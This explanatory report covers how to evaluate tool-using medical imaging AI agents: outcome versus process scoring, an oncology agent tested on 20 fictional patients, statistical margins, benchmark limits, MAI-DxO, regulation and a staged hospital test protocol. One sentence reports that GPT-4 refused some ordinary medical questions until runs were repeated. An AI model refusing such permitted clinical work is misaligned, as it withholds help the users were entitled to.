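Agents are easier to check than models that only write an answer, because the harness records every tool call and output. An evaluator can use this record to confirm, for example, that the agent opened last year's scan, without relying on the agent's own account. But the evaluator can't tell from the record whether the scan affected the answer, so the record works best with tests that change the evidence.

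### The case for judging only the outcome

Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis, whatever process produced it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they do. If an agent were right more often than doctors in a large trial on similar patients, rejecting it because its steps looked wrong could lead to avoidable deaths.

Experts don't always reason in explicit steps. When Jiang and colleagues interviewed clinicians from five hospitals, some said they could form a first diagnosis by intuition, then check it against the features in the image. A process score based on a fixed order of steps could penalise an agent for working this way, or for skipping a measurement when the disease is obvious.

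RAD-DINO writes no reasoning, so it would get zero on most process scores. Yet in Lotfinia and colleagues' test, its balanced accuracy was at least 3 points higher than that of every VLM on the questions given to both.

These are good reasons not to require a particular sequence of steps or a well-written explanation, but they are weaker reasons to ignore the process, because tests that change the evidence don't penalise valid shortcuts. An agent that recognises a disease at a glance should still change its answer when the disease is no longer there. RAD-DINO, which produces no text, did better than every VLM on the image swaps.

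The comparison with drugs also depends on having a clinical trial. A benchmark with a few hundred questions, some of which models can answer from the text alone, is much weaker evidence than a trial. Unlike a drug, an agent can also change after testing, whenever its developer updates the model or a tool.

Hospitals often can't check an individual answer against the patient's outcome before the doctor has to decide what to do. It may take months to learn whether a nodule was cancer, and if the agent wrongly clears a patient, the hospital may never find out. But the doctor can already check whether the agent compared the right scans.

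## How far do test scores carry over to patient care?

Test scores are weak evidence of how an imaging agent would perform in a hospital. Many tests are small, and they often leave out difficult parts of a radiologist's job, such as finding the right slice of a scan. A prospective trial, in which researchers set their plan before following new patients, would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one for an imaging agent that uses tools.

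### An oncology agent and 20 invented patients

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built an agent that recommends cancer treatment. Its core model, a text-only version of GPT-4, could use GPT-4 Vision to write reports on scans, MedSAM to outline tumours, and three classifiers to predict genetic features of a tumour from pathology slides. The agent could also do arithmetic and search Google, PubMed and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and drugs. After using its tools, it retrieved passages from about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations.

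The test used 20 fictional patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, paired with real images. For one patient, the agent had MedSAM outline the tumour on two scans and calculated that the tumour's area had grown by a factor of 3.89. The agent also looked up the patient's mutations before writing a treatment plan.

Four clinicians graded the results. Each headline percentage has a different denominator, and none of them is the 20 patients:

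| Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 87.5% correct tool use | 56 of 64 required tool calls |
| 91.0% correct conclusions | 223 of 245 statements |
| 75.5% accurate citations | 194 of 257 citations |
| 87.2% with tools | 95 of 109 points that experts expected in the answers |
| 30.3% without tools | 33 of the same 109 points |

The 87.5% is recall, because the eight failures were calls the agent never made. It also made two unnecessary calls, both of which failed, so its precision was 56 out of 58, or 97%.

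The 91.0% is the share of the agent's statements that were correct, although the abstract gives it as a share of cases. The agent wrote about 12 statements per patient, and 22 of the 245 were wrong, including six that the clinicians considered potentially harmful. Depending on how the errors were spread across patients, anywhere from 0 to 18 patients could have received an answer with no errors. If the errors were independent, about six patients would have received one.

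The increase from 30.3% to 87.2% is much larger than the gains from tools in other studies, but GPT-4 without tools had no access to the scans or slides, so it couldn't determine whether a tumour had grown. It also lacked the medical documents that the agent had. The comparison shows that the agent could obtain evidence that GPT-4 alone lacked, but it doesn't show whether tools help a model that already has access to the image.

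In two cases, the agent pointed out that a tool's result contradicted the patient's description about a mutation, and it recommended another genetic test. The user had prompted it to use the tools in both cases.

### What can 20 patients show?

As in ChestAgentBench, results for the same patient are not independent. The 95% margin of error on the 91.0% is therefore probably between 3.6 percentage points (if the statements were independent) and 12.5 points (if each patient's statements were all correct or all wrong).

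The difference of 57 points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 patients, so access to the tools and documents mattered. But 20 patients are far too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes. An agent that made no dangerous errors in 20 patients could still make them in as many as 14% of patients overall.

Ferber and colleagues ran each case only once, except when GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question. They then discarded the run and started again until it complied, so the scores don't include refusals that a hospital would face. In a separate test, they made 300 versions of the cases by changing the patients' age, sex and origin. The agent's choice of tools varied more in cases that needed many tools, whatever the patient's background.

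The uncertainty is also large in bigger tests. For a simple proportion p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

GPT-5.4 scored 31.54% on the 107 tasks in MedCTA, the test by Ashraf and colleagues. The margin of error is about nine points, so the true score could be anywhere from 23% to 40%. This margin assumes each task was marked right or wrong. Some tasks may have earned partial credit, since 31.54% of 107 is not a whole number, but that would only make the margin smaller. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 920 tasks.

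This margin accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the test, not for differences between those cases and a hospital's patients. Adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't remove those differences.

### Six differences between tests and practice

Ferber and colleagues used only one or two slices per patient, which a radiologist had chosen from images at the team's own hospital. The case descriptions also gave the locations of the tumours to be measured. In practice, an agent would have to search a full scan, and in ABRA no model scored above 0.02 out of 1 for finding new lesions that way.

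Multiple-choice scores may overstate how well an agent would diagnose patients, who don't arrive with a list of possible diagnoses. MedRAX with GPT-4o scored 63.1% on six-option questions. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't otherwise answer, it got only about 56% right without guessing. Yao and colleagues also found that answer options can help a model even when the images are removed.

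If test images are public, a model may already have seen them during training. Ferber and colleagues trained and tested their pathology classifiers on data from the same public collection, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 Vision may have trained on some of the scans. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, DenseNet's specificity was 15 points higher on public test sets than at new hospitals. Familiar images may be one reason, but differences in patients and equipment could also have contributed.

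Many large X-ray collections get their answer keys from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If the radiologist missed a disease, an agent that finds it is marked wrong. The software can also misread a report. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026), an AI system checked 638 CT reports and flagged 90 (14.1%), mostly for text in the wrong section. This shows that reports can be poorly organized sources for an answer key, but it doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

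**Disease rates.** Microsoft's CARE-X detected free air in the abdomen with 89% sensitivity and 94% specificity. If half the patients had the condition, 94% of its positive results would be correct. If only 3% had it, as might happen in a hospital, 31% would be correct.

A software update reversed the ranking of two cancer models in Cai and colleagues' ultrasound study. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest retraining their CT agent whenever its tools change substantially. But the retrained agent might behave differently, so the old test results would no longer apply to it. Ferber and colleagues note that a developer may change a model without announcing it.

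### MAI-DxO: diagnosis without reading the scans

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in an October 2026 paper in *Science*, avoids some of these problems. The agent simulates a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, then chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order before it gives a diagnosis, with no answer options to pick from.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

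| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | General physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the agent was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases and 1.7 times as accurate on emergency cases. The size of its advantage therefore depends on which patients are in the test. The comparison also leaves out the specialists to whom general physicians would refer many of the hardest cases.

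MAI-DxO appears to have read no images. In the 2025 version of the test, it exchanged messages with another model that had the case file. When MAI-DxO ordered a scan, the other model replied with written findings, and it made up plausible results for tests that were missing from the file. MAI-DxO therefore never had to interpret a scan itself, much like the models that were given a perfect detector in ABRA. Its scores are evidence that it can choose tests and combine written results, but they don't show how it would handle a misread X-ray.

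The study also didn't measure whether patients did better. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

### Trials with doctors

Fan and colleagues searched for medical agents up to July 2026 and found that prospective testing was uncommon across medicine, not only in imaging. They cite an earlier review of 519 studies of language models in health care, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care.

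An accurate model also doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. Fan and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which doctors had access to a language model, though neither tested an imaging agent. One found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning, while the other found that doctors made better decisions about managing patients.

*Astra* (2026) describes a reader study that could be adapted for agents, although Astra only writes CT reports and doesn't call tools. The study used 40 chest scans and 40 abdominal scans, and four radiologists reported on each set. Each radiologist wrote half of their reports with Astra and half without it. Two weeks later, they reported on the same scans again with the conditions reversed. Senior radiologists then scored the reports without knowing which ones had been written with Astra.

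This design compares each doctor with themselves on the same scans, so differences in skill between doctors matter less. Its main weakness for testing safety is the small number of scans. If a system is right 90% of the time, 40 scans will include only about four of its mistakes, too few to measure how often doctors catch them.

### What regulators ask

Software that diagnoses patients generally needs approval as a medical device in the United States and the European Union. Regulators expect a device to have a specific purpose, which Ferber and colleagues say restricts the approval of a general-purpose medical model. They propose building agents from specialised tools that companies can validate and update separately. But the combined system would still need its own test, because separate approvals wouldn't show whether the agent chooses the right tool or detects a tool's errors.

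Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a fixed sequence of tool calls may suit regulators better than an agent that chooses its own, because they may require stable behaviour that researchers can test in clinical studies. A hospital could accept that restriction for a routine task without losing much of the agent's value.

Updates are another difficulty. US law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve some planned software changes in advance. This could cover a scheduled update to a segmenter, but probably not an unannounced change to the core model. Privacy rules also limit which models a hospital can use. Ferber and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients because using it would have meant sending their data to a company's servers.

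### A test protocol for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and 3% of its X-rays show one. It should first record the exact versions of the core model, the tools and the prompt, and write down which results would end the project. It could then test the agent in six stages:

| Stage | Cases | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local cases | 1,000 consecutive X-rays, plus 170 more with a collapsed lung | Sensitivity, specificity and how often the agent declines to answer |
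| 2. Steps | 200 of these cases | Whether the agent gathered the necessary evidence and its answer followed from it |
| 3. Tool failures | 100 cases, each with a correct, a wrong and a missing tool output | How often the answer changes and whether the agent reports a problem |
| 4. Repeated runs | The same 100 cases, five times each | Changed answers and mistakes that recur every time |
| 5. Silent use | All new X-rays for two months | The same scores as in stage 1, plus delays and crashes |
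| 6. Doctors with the agent | 80 cases, including 20 that the agent got wrong | Accuracy, reading time and how often doctors accept a wrong answer |

Stage 1 should use consecutive X-rays to preserve the hospital's disease rate and share of poor images. The X-rays should be recent and unpublished, so that no model has trained on them, and each patient should contribute only one. Two radiologists should confirm each diagnosis, using later scans where possible, because the original report may be wrong.

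About 30 of the 1,000 X-rays will show a collapsed lung. If the agent finds 27 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Adding the 170 extra cases reduces the margin to about 4 points. Those cases shouldn't count towards the share of alarms that are correct, because they make the condition look more common than it is.

The hospital also has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more patient. Fan and colleagues describe a standard measure for this, called net benefit:

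true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × p / (1 − p),

where n is the number of patients and p is the lowest probability of disease at which the hospital would want an urgent check. Suppose agent A finds 27 of the 30 patients with 58 false alarms, while agent B finds 29 with 194. If p is 5%, finding one patient is worth 19 false alarms. A's net benefit is then 0.024 and B's is 0.019, so A is better. B would be better only if the hospital accepted more than 68 false alarms for each extra patient found.

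Stage 2 reuses cases from stage 1 so that the hospital can count how many correct answers came from a sound process. In stage 3, the wrong outputs should be plausible ones, such as an outline from another patient's X-ray. The correct outputs serve as a control.

During silent use, the agent runs on new patients, but the doctors treating them don't see its answers. This exposes practical problems, such as missing images, before the agent can influence care. A separate radiologist should promptly review any collapsed lung that only the agent reports, so that the test doesn't leave a patient untreated.

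Stage 6 can follow the design of the Astra study, with each doctor reading every case once with the agent and once without. The 20 wrong answers should be real mistakes from the earlier stages. Eight doctors would then have 160 chances in total to catch a mistake. Because mistakes are more common in this test than in practice, the hospital should report results separately for cases the agent got right and cases it got wrong.

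If the agent passes, the hospital should keep checking a sample of its answers, because an agent that makes no dangerous errors in 300 cases could still have a true dangerous-error rate of 1%. The hospital should also keep a private set of cases and retest the agent on them whenever the core model, a tool or a scanner changes.
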